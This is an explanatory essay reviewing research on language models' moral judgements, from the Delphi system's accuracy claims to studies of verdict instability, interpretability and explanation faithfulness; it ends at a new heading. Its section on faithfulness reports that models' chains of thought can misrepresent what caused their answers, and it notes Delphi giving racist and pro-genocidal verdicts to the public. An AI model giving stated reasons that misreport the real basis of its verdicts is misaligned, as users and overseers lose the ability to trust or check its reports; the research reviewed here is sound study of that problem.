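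Suppose someone asks a language model for a one-word answer to whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. The model converts the question into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of steps called layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. If "wrong" has a probability of 80%, the model will most likely output it. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought, but users can often switch this off. The model then still does a very long calculation but outputs only the verdict. The verdict alone does not show whether the calculation depended on the breach of trust or merely on the word "private".

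### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi, an early system that gave short moral verdicts on everyday situations described in a few words (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). For "ignoring a phone call", it returned "It's rude", and for "ignoring an unknown phone call", "It's okay". It gave a favourable verdict on killing a bear to save your child and an unfavourable one on killing a bear to please your child.

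Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples that the researchers assembled from five existing datasets. The largest dataset began with one-sentence situations from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5am.

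The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples represent far fewer separate human judgements. Its largest source has 292,000 rules of thumb but supplied about 1.5 million of the examples. The researchers multiplied the rules by turning statements into questions, adding details of the situation and varying the grammar. They also reversed some rules automatically, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". Some other sources only labelled actions acceptable or unacceptable, so the researchers took the wording of those verdicts from a list they had written themselves.

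Each example paired a situation with a verdict but gave no reasons for it, and Delphi learned to produce verdicts of the same kind. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critical response, note that the researchers had not yet released key details of the training. They presume that it adjusted the parameters to maximise a sum of this form:

log p(verdict 1 | situation 1) + log p(verdict 2 | situation 2) + …

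Training maximises the sum of log p over all the verdicts in the data, where p is the probability that the model gives to each verdict. Suppose 100 people judge the same situation, and 70 write "it's rude" while 30 write "it's okay". If the model gives "it's rude" a probability of q, the sum is 70 log q + 30 log(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore match the division of opinion. But if it outputs only its most probable verdict, every user will read "it's rude", with no sign that 30 people disagreed.

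Delphi had sources of moral information besides the Norm Bank. The researchers started with a version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that had extra training on common-sense questions. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that training on 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples gave 86.9% accuracy on new examples, compared with 93.2% for the full set. This suggests that the earlier training on ordinary text supplied much of what Delphi needed to predict people's verdicts.

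### What did Delphi's accuracy measure?

The 2021 preprint reports several kinds of accuracy for Delphi, including "92.1% accuracy vetted by humans". The table shows how Delphi and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored when they judged situations in their own words and when they chose a label. The last column shows the score for always choosing the most common label.

| What counted as correct | Delphi | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Most common label |
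|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right label from good, discretionary and bad | 80.4% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| The same, after merging good and discretionary | 94.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Crowdworkers accepting the written verdict | 92.1% | – | 83.9% | – |

Delphi's accuracy rises by 14 points when the researchers merge the label "good" with "discretionary", which means that the choice is up to the individual. Many of Delphi's errors were therefore about whether an act was praiseworthy or only permissible. The researchers defend the merger by arguing that the boundary is often unclear.

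The preprint's abstract compares Delphi's 92.1% with 52.3% for GPT-3, but these figures come from different tests. Delphi's is the share of its written verdicts that crowdworkers accepted, and GPT-3's is its accuracy at choosing between two labels. On the crowdworkers' test, GPT-3 scored 83.9% when given 30 examples, so Delphi's lead was about 8 points rather than 40.

The 2025 paper reports a score of 92.8% for Delphi, against 79.5% for the newer GPT-4 without examples. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's verdicts on 1,000 randomly chosen test items was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is easier to pass than one that requires raters to reach the same verdict independently, because someone who would have called it rude to ignore a friend's call might still accept "it's okay" as plausible. The researchers did not record who the raters were, and they say they release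 the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements as correct. The 92.8% therefore measures how often crowdworkers found Delphi's verdicts plausible, not how often the verdicts were morally right.

The test items also came from the same sources as the training data. When members of the public chose the questions, Delphi did worse. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi gave approving answers about spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and a disapproving answer only at $15 billion. Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean.

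Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of 8,094 statements that assigned a human right to a group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed most often when the statement was about poor or homeless people. When "have" was changed to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Two explanations fit these verdicts. Delphi may have treated the first version as a claim about the world as it is, in which many poor people cannot exercise their rights, or the word "should" may have made agreement more likely.

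### Predicting a judgement and making one

Delphi's developers describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgements and does not prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement is by nature a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that outputs one cannot avoid prescribing. The wording supports them, because Delphi outputs "It's rude", which expresses a moral opinion, rather than reporting that most of the American crowdworkers surveyed would call the act rude.

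The dispute matters because the same data can be suitable for describing moral opinion but not for giving moral verdicts. Researchers who want to describe moral opinion should collect conflicting judgements, because people disagree. A system that returns a single verdict has to settle those conflicts, and Delphi does so by following the most common patterns in its data. Talat and colleagues object that people arrive at moral views through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. A similar system trained in 1800 on the opinions of slaveholders would have produced a confident defence of slavery.

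They also question whose opinions Delphi learned. In the source datasets that describe their crowdworkers, most were white and lived in the United States. The 2025 paper acknowledges that Delphi's training data came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers.

They also object that many of the verdicts are not about morality. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk when allergic to soy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second reports a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues (2025) answer that recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions, so they include both. That is a reasonable defence of verdicts about manners, but not of the soy milk verdict, because risking an allergic reaction breaks no convention. A user who reads "It's bad" cannot tell whether Delphi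 has classed the act as immoral, rude or unhealthy.

### Does a language model have moral intuitions?

Haidt's and Huemer's definitions of a moral intuition both require a conscious subject. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any AI system could be conscious. Delphi's verdicts are no evidence that it is conscious, because its developers trained it to produce the words people write when an act seems wrong to them, and it would produce those words whether or not anything seemed wrong to it.

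"Intuition" can also be defined functionally, as a verdict that a system reaches directly from a case, without deriving it from premises it can report. The system need not be conscious. Because a smoke alarm would fit this definition, it is reasonable to require also that the verdicts respond to many features of a case in combination, as a practised person's do. Delphi partly meets this requirement. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity and found that when an added detail made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. It matched people in 74.5% of cases when the size of the change also had to be right.

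They also built a hybrid version that fits the functional sense less well. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the hybrid gets Delphi's verdicts on the whole event, on several paraphrases and on its parts, "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then keeps as many of these verdicts as it can without contradiction, and the majority of those kept determines the answer. A user can inspect every verdict that contributed. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on hard questions from the public website, but 2 points less accurate on Norm Bank questions. Many of its premises are still unexplained verdicts from Delphi, so the hybrid reasons explicitly from something like intuitions.

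Unlike Delphi, a modern chatbot will usually give reasons when asked. But people can fluently defend a survey answer they never gave, so the fluency of a chatbot's reasons does not show that they led to its verdict. Researchers need to know what actually caused the verdict before they can check the reasons given for it.

One way to know what lies behind a model's verdicts is to determine it through training. Researchers can train a model to choose between pairs of acts according to randomly chosen weights, for example 0.6 for physical harm, 0.3 for deception and 0.1 for breaking a promise. The training data would contain the choices but not the weights. The researchers could then ask the model how much each consideration matters to its choices. One correct answer would be weak evidence that the model has access to the weights, because most people would guess that physical harm matters more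 than a broken promise. But if the researchers repeated the experiment with many sets of weights, some of them strange, and the model's reports matched the weights, the model would have some access to what determines its choices. Its verdicts in that task would then have premises it can report, so they would not be intuitions even in the functional sense.

Such a result would apply directly only to the weights the researchers had trained. Ordinary training may not leave a model with anything as simple as three numbers. A model might also describe a simple rule correctly but fail to describe the mixture of influences behind its answer about a partner's messages.

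### Does it use heuristics?

Gigerenzer's sense of "heuristic" fits a language model's internal workings badly, because the model normally processes every word of a short question before it answers, rather than stopping at the first decisive cue. Its verdicts could still depend on only one or two of those words, and researchers can check for this by changing the others.

*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow heuristics" to mean something closer to attribute substitution, in which a model relies on superficial features of the language instead of on what is wrong. Its example is a model that rejects a call to shoot immigrants but accepts a suggestion to donate a boat "for them to go home". Both are hostile to immigrants, but only the first contains an obviously violent word. If a model reliably treats such pairs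 differently, the choice of words is affecting its answers.

This still leaves more than one explanation. The model may have replaced the question of whether the text is wrong with the easier question of whether it contains violent words. Or it may, in effect, have assessed the hostility of both remarks but missed the sarcasm in the second, as a person with poor English might. That would be a failure of understanding rather than the substitution of an easier question. It could even be correct to call a text less wrong when it contains no threat, since a call for violence is worse than an insult.

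Larger patterns of bias raise the same difficulty. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025) reports that language models prefer inaction more strongly than people do, and that they are also biased towards answering "no". A single question can't distinguish these two biases. Suppose Maria must either report a colleague's theft or keep quiet. The table shows how a model would answer two questions about her if one of these biases alone determined both answers.

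| What settles the answers | "Should Maria report him?" | "Should Maria keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for inaction | No | Yes |
| A bias towards "no" | No | No |
| A judgement that she should report him | Yes | No |

The two tendencies lead to the same answer to the first question, so a researcher who asks only that question cannot tell them apart. The bias towards "no" makes the model contradict itself, because Maria has to do one or the other. This is strong evidence of an error, and recognising it requires no theory of wrongness. However, the error could arise at the last step. The model might correctly represent that Maria should report the theft and still give too high a probability to the word "no". Further training could cause this if raters reward cautious answers or refusals of harmful requests.

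The preference for inaction is not contradictory. A model that treats doing harm as worse than allowing it may have learned this principle from human writing and then applied it more strictly than people do. Critics who call that a mistake have to argue that the principle is false or that the model exaggerates it.

In many dilemmas, the option that follows a rule is also the option of doing nothing. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models short dilemmas, including one in which the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. In the basic versions, 19 of the 22 models usually avoided breaking the rule. A model that answers "I refuse to kill the leader" might do so because of a rule against killing, a preference for inaction or a habit of refusing.

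When Sauter and Schirmer added vivid descriptions of suffering, such as terrified screams, most models became more willing to break the rule. This looks like the affect heuristic, but the models need not have had any feelings. They could have been weighing how badly the hostages were suffering, which the screams indicate and which is relevant to whether to break the rule. Most models responded most strongly to explicit statements of what breaking the rule would achieve, while the 132 people in a small survey responded most strongly when a victim was someone close to them.

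Delphi's design involves one clear substitution. A user who asks whether an act is wrong receives a prediction of what crowdworkers would write. Predicting verdicts is easier than establishing what is wrong. The developers say openly that they trained Delphi to predict verdicts, but users are the people most likely to miss the substitution.

### Looking inside the models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They examined seven base models and the same seven after further training to follow instructions.

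Researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. To find a "care" direction, they took the average activations for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far the activations for each post lay along each direction.

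In all seven base models, the directions helped to separate posts about each of the five concerns from the comparison posts. The models had therefore picked up these distinctions from ordinary text, before anyone trained them to be good assistants. Further training sharpened the distinction for care in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but blurred all five distinctions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

The separation was often far from complete. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Yu and colleagues report only that every result was above 0.55 at the layer they chose because the direction worked best there. A direction might also reflect a topic more than a moral concern. For instance, if scenarios about sanctity often mention bodies and sex, a direction that picks out those subjects will also pick out many posts about sanctity.

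The researchers tested whether the directions affect a model's output by adding different amounts of each one to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted towards that foundation in proportion to the amount added. The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features, some of which they could interpret. In one Llama model, features connected with care included one group for physical suffering and another for emotional distress.

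The researchers changed something inside the model and kept the question the same, which gives better evidence about causes than any pattern in the verdicts alone. But the experiment shows what happens when someone adds to a direction, not how much the model relies on that direction without this intervention. Similarly, the hypnosis experiments did not show that disgust produces people's ordinary verdicts. And because the questionnaire measured general values, the results do not explain why a model condemns a particular act.

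Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are more than "stochastic parrots mimicking moral language", and that the separate directions support theories that human morality has several independent foundations. The first conclusion is reasonable if it means that the models organise moral concepts internally. The second goes further than the evidence. The researchers sorted the scenarios by foundation before looking for the directions, and people may use different words to write about loyalty and fairness even if both are based on a single concern, such as harm.

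Researchers could build on these methods to show that a model substitutes an easier attribute for wrongness. They might start with the feature for physical suffering and write some cases where an act causes pain but isn't wrong, such as a surgeon setting a child's broken leg, and others where an act is wrong but may cause no physical pain, such as a man quietly emptying his grandmother's bank account. If the model condemns the surgeon, but no longer does so when the researchers suppress the feature, then suffering is driving the verdict in a case where almost everyone agrees it should not.

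They would also need to check what else the model had computed. If its activations carried the information that the surgeon was treating the child, but changing that information made no difference to the verdict, the model would be basing its verdict on suffering and not using a fact it had available. If the information was missing, the model would have represented the case wrongly. If the verdict was less severe when the treatment was more clearly necessary, the model would be weighing suffering against benefit but getting the balance wrong. Only the first model would be substituting suffering for wrongness, though all three might output the word "wrong".

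## How reliable are AI moral verdicts, and do reasons improve them?

Two models can output the word "wrong" for different reasons, but few researchers look inside the models to tell these reasons apart. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared the verdicts with a reference answer, for example from crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 checked whether a model's verdicts were consistent. Nearly half (48%) asked the models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

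### Why agreement is not accuracy

A model's rate of agreement with people measures its accuracy only if the people are right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In mathematics, unlike ethics, researchers could catch those mistakes by checking the answers.

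Combining those opinions into reference answers can also produce contradictions. Suppose three people judge a man who missed his friend's wedding, and all agree that he acted wrongly if and only if he had promised to go and his absence hurt his friend. Ann thinks both things are true. Ben thinks he promised but didn't hurt his friend, and Carla thinks he hurt his friend but never promised. Most of them therefore think he promised, most think he hurt his friend, and most think he didn't act wrongly. A model trained or scored on the majority answers would have to give all three, which together contradict the principle everyone started from.

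Snoswell and colleagues conclude that, outside extreme cases, researchers should stop comparing models' verdicts with a single right answer. They recommend checking instead whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people accept, whether adequate reasons support it, and whether the model treats similar cases alike. Only ten of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Judging verdicts by a reasonable range suits questions on which thoughtful people disagree, but someone must still decide where the range ends, and a verdict inside it can be wrong. Consistency tests and framing experiments on people need only the weaker assumption that some change to the question makes no moral difference.

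### How often do verdicts flip?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?* and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Another model then rewrote every post in 11 ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that each kept the original conflict.

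Researchers can run this test more cleanly on models than on people, because a model can receive each version in a new session, with no memory of its first answer.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same post three times | 8.3% (the three verdicts were not all the same) |
| A sentence removed, or an irrelevant detail added or altered | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence added, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
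| The story retold from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message, which sets up the model's task | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the story | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate for small edits as noise because it is below the 8.3% rate at which verdicts varied on unedited posts. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 8.3% includes every post on which any of three verdicts differed, while the 7.5% counts only edits after which a single new verdict differed from the model's usual one. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of the small edits, although its three verdicts on the unedited post differed only 3.9% of the time. Small edits therefore probably have a modest effect.

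The effect of point of view is much larger. If each conflict has one correct verdict, a flip rate of 24.3% implies, as with framing effects in people, that at least 12% of the verdicts on the original and retold posts were wrong. On average, two models agreed on 71% of the posts, so by the same reasoning their average error rate was at least 15%. These minimums would be lower if some conflicts allow more than one acceptable verdict, for instance if it is equally fair to blame the other person or no one. But 58% of all the flips that the rewritten posts caused were less subtle, because they changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

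A change in point of view may be morally relevant, though. A reader can reasonably discount a story that someone tells in his own defence, and has less reason to discount the same story from a neutral narrator. The models also received different prompts for each format, and the table shows that changing the instructions can by itself alter verdicts. So the 24.3% is probably neither entirely due to point of view nor entirely error.

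One post shows that a small change in wording can change a verdict. A man's girlfriend often gets anxious after having caffeine. When she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and gently tries to talk her out of it, which upsets her. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him. His confidence may be evidence about his character, but it does not change what he did.

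The instructions had large effects too. When models received only the story, the share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of responses contained no clear verdict. A person who types in her problem may therefore get sympathetic advice from a model that would have blamed her if asked to choose a verdict. The 55% in the table is less certain than the other figures because another model sorted this free-form advice into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of the verdicts, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice implicated the narrator.

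Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything in the story, but their comparison is not quite fair. They tested changes to the story on all the posts, where more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person, by far the most stable verdict. They tested changes to the instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so a larger share of its cases were unstable.

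All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five more recent models on scenarios that included ten paraphrased pairs. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs. But paraphrases are among the milder changes, and ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often verdicts flip.

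### Irrelevant and relevant context

Experimenters have tried to influence people's moral judgements with foul smells. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Before a moral question, they inserted an unrelated short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a bad smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

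Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, and more likely to condemn other people. In scenarios with an obvious answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, would follow the rule by over 30% on average, but pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Across the models, the largest average drop for an unpleasant story compared with a neutral one was a little over 10%, so most of the effect on Llama came from having any extra text at all. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, was more stable. The stories did not significantly change its verdicts on other people's conduct, either in short descriptions or in Reddit posts.

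A reliable judge should respond to morally relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones, such as a bad smell. Sauter and Schirmer found that adding context to their dilemmas typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. The context made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described someone's suffering or turned a stranger into a relative. People in their survey shifted by similar amounts (8 points for explicit benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for relatives). Most moral theories count at least the first two as relevant, so these shifts don't by themselves show unreliability.

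A model's agreement with people on the basic dilemmas was a poor guide to whether it would respond to new details as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the basic dilemmas, and a small open model called OpenHermes on only 35%. But when the new detail was about benefits or suffering, OpenHermes's judgements shifted more like people's than GPT-4o mini's did. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the two models could easily rank differently in a larger one. Still, the result suggests that a researcher who tests only one version of each case may learn little about how a model will judge another version.

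### Does more deliberation help?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models designed to reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. These models' verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time when the instructions changed, compared with roughly 22% to 28% for the ordinary models under similar changes. The improvement is small at most, and deliberation may not be the cause, since the two groups consisted mostly of different models.

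In nearly half of the chains of thought that the researchers could read, the model checked its conclusion or considered another interpretation. Verdicts were less stable on scenarios where it did so. When a model did some checking under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to check on the same scenarios, which suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the instability, rather than that checking makes verdicts worse.

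Madur's comparison is better controlled, because each model answered the same 100 scenarios with its thinking mode on and off. Turning it on changed the yes-or-no verdict in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism, and that label changed more often, in 9% to 19% of cases. Some of these changes were due to chance, since when Madur repeated a question without changing the mode, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the label on up to 22.

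The models also differed in how much they wrote in thinking mode before answering. Claude averaged 33 tokens, or pieces of words, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude's average is only a sentence or two, which leaves little room for reasoning to change the answer.

On 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking. Madur cautions that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. He also picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some of the disagreement was probably due to chance and would have disappeared in any second round. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed.

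Madur wrote the scenarios himself and did not assign correct answers to them, so even a clear rise in agreement would not show that thinking had made the verdicts more accurate. The models might have come to agree on a wrong answer.

### The same verdict for different reasons

People and models can also agree on a verdict but disagree about why it is right. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 500 short cases and chose the grounds for many of their verdicts from a fixed list. Several models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

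The grounds matched much less well. In everyday cases, participants could choose any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two choices by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. If one person picks harm and promises and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. The table shows the average overlap.

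| Who is compared | Everyday cases | Cases about excuses for not doing a duty |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| One leading model with another | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| A person with a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that agreement on verdicts does not show agreement on moral grounds, but the first row shows that this is nearly as true of two people. The close resemblance among the leading models is more striking. Someone who asks three of them for their reasons may think she has three independent opinions when she has something closer to one.

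Different reasons for the same verdict matter because they can lead to different verdicts in another case. Suppose a person and a model both judge that it is wrong for a woman to read her partner's messages. The person's reason is the breach of trust, and the model's is the distress the partner will feel. If the partner will never find out, only the person's reason still applies.

All this assumes that the model's stated reasons are related to its verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 13 models gave with the choices they made in six classic dilemmas. Other models sorted the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying society's rules, to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, which the researchers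 say account for only about 20% of people's reasoning.

Overall, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, high-minded reasons often accompanied choices that the researchers associated with a lower stage, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was smallest in large models trained to reason.

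The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. A man who refuses to steal a drug for his dying wife might fear prison or believe that everyone's property deserves respect, so we can't tell his stage from his refusal alone. Kasat and colleagues also argue that a model which reasons at the same stage in every dilemma is not responding to the dilemmas at all, but a person who consistently applied universal principles would get the same score.

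### Finding what matters

Nearly all the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used scenarios already reduced to the morally important facts. They think most of the model's task is therefore done for it, since it doesn't have to pick out those facts itself. By contrast, a person asking for advice about a quarrel at work may give many irrelevant details and mention only in passing that she read a colleague's private email.

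*Discerning What Matters* tested the ability to pick out such facts. In the first of its two experiments, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told that some came from models. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

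The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that gave fewer hints about what mattered and included irrelevant detail. This time, three models' answers were significantly worse than the human answers at identifying the relevant features. The human answers have a score of 0, and a model's answer with a score of β would win a comparison with the human one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β). The table converts the significant scores for identifying features into these probabilities.

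| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Apart from Claude's result, the differences are small, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The human answers were also strong, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. Irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop, since the published scenarios, unlike the new ones, could have been in the models' training data.

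The raters were ordinary people, and they did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to other participants'. The philosophers may have been no better at the task, or the raters may not have been able to recognise better answers. If the raters could not recognise them, the models' scores partly measure how well their answers read.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Several of the same researchers have since tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had the models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat conversations and had the models list the features again. The new method needs no human answers for comparison, which is an advantage because people who take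 online surveys increasingly use AI to answer them.

The researchers used another program to score how similar the two lists were in meaning. Added noise often changed the number of features, but the average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. A much smaller and older model sometimes scored no higher than the unrelated lists, so the method can detect at least some failures.

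This is encouraging evidence that newer models are less easily distracted. It does not show that they pick out the right features, and the researchers note that a model could score perfectly by producing the same generic list every time. The measure could also miss an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case and then, once the noise is added, repeats nine of them word for word but leaves out the private email. If the closest remaining feature has a similarity of 0.6 to the missing one, the average is still 0.96. The same paper counts *MoReBench* (2025), which tests how models reason about moral questions as well as what they conclude, among other recent studies with pessimistic findings.

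### Does the explanation name the real cause?

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the verdict. To test this, researchers change one thing in the question and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

The post about the cup of tea is a small test of this kind. After the narrator's last sentence changed, the models' explanations called him "paternalistic" and "judgmental and unsupportive", and blamed him for not respecting his girlfriend's autonomy. But he had treated her exactly the same way in the original post, when most of the models blamed no one. His conduct therefore cannot explain why the verdict changed, though it may be part of the reason for the new verdict.

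Researchers need to run both versions of a question many times, because a model may change its verdict even when the question stays the same. According to Kasat and colleagues, Turpin and others showed in 2023 that a model's chain of thought can systematically misrepresent what caused its answer. In 2025, Chen and others found that such misrepresentation was also common in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason before answering. Those results concern reasoning in general, and none of the papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues had applied such a test to moral verdicts.

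Researchers can more easily detect that a model has left out a cause of its verdict than that it has named a false one. To test a reason the model gives, they can remove it from the case. If a model condemns a salesman "because he lied about the car's age", they can write a version in which he tells the truth. If the model condemns him just as often, its verdict probably did not depend on the lie, though the model might have had a second reason that was sufficient by itself.

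The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it gives them before or after it chooses. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. When the models reasoned before choosing, they gave mostly deontological reasons, such as treating everyone equally, but when they explained their choice afterwards, they gave mostly reasons about consequences, such as saving more lives.

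At least one of these sets of reasons might be inaccurate, as when people defend a survey answer they never gave. But reasoning first could also change how a model decides, in which case each set might accurately explain the decision it came with. The classification of reasons also matters, since Samway and colleagues count "save the vulnerable" as deontological, although a consequentialist could defend it because vulnerable people would suffer more.

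### When do reasons add evidence?

A convincing explanation supports a verdict only if the model is less likely to produce one when the verdict is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80% of moral questions and writes convincing explanations for 90% of its right verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. A reader who is convinced by an explanation should still think there is an 80% chance that the verdict is right, because the explanation has affected how confident she feels without giving her any evidence.

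Checking an AI's explanations can help a reader judge which of its verdicts to trust. Suppose that 80 of 100 verdicts are right, and that she examines the facts and logic of each explanation. If she finds no fault with 90% of the explanations for right verdicts and 50% of those for wrong ones, 72 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones pass her check. A verdict that passes then has an 88% chance of being right, compared with 44% for one that fails (8 of 18).

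A model's explanation can help a reader assess its verdict even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that verdict. If a model points out that a planned surprise party would force a recovering alcoholic to spend the evening in a bar, that is a good reason to change the plan, whatever went on inside the model. The reader can judge the argument for herself, and once she has, she no longer needs to rely on the model's verdict.

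The faithfulness of a model's stated reasons matters to someone who wants to predict what it will do in cases they haven't seen. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification is valuable only if the model would give the same consideration the same weight in similar situations. A hospital could test this before using a model to advise its staff. If the model's stated reason for advising against a treatment is that the patient has refused it, the hospital can vary the refusal, the patient's age and the cost of the treatment. If the verdict changes with the refusal but not with the cost, the stated reason predicts the model's behaviour and gives the staff some basis for trusting it in the next case. If the verdict changes with the cost instead, the staff should not rely on even a well-written explanation.

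## When should one rely on another's unexplained moral judgement?

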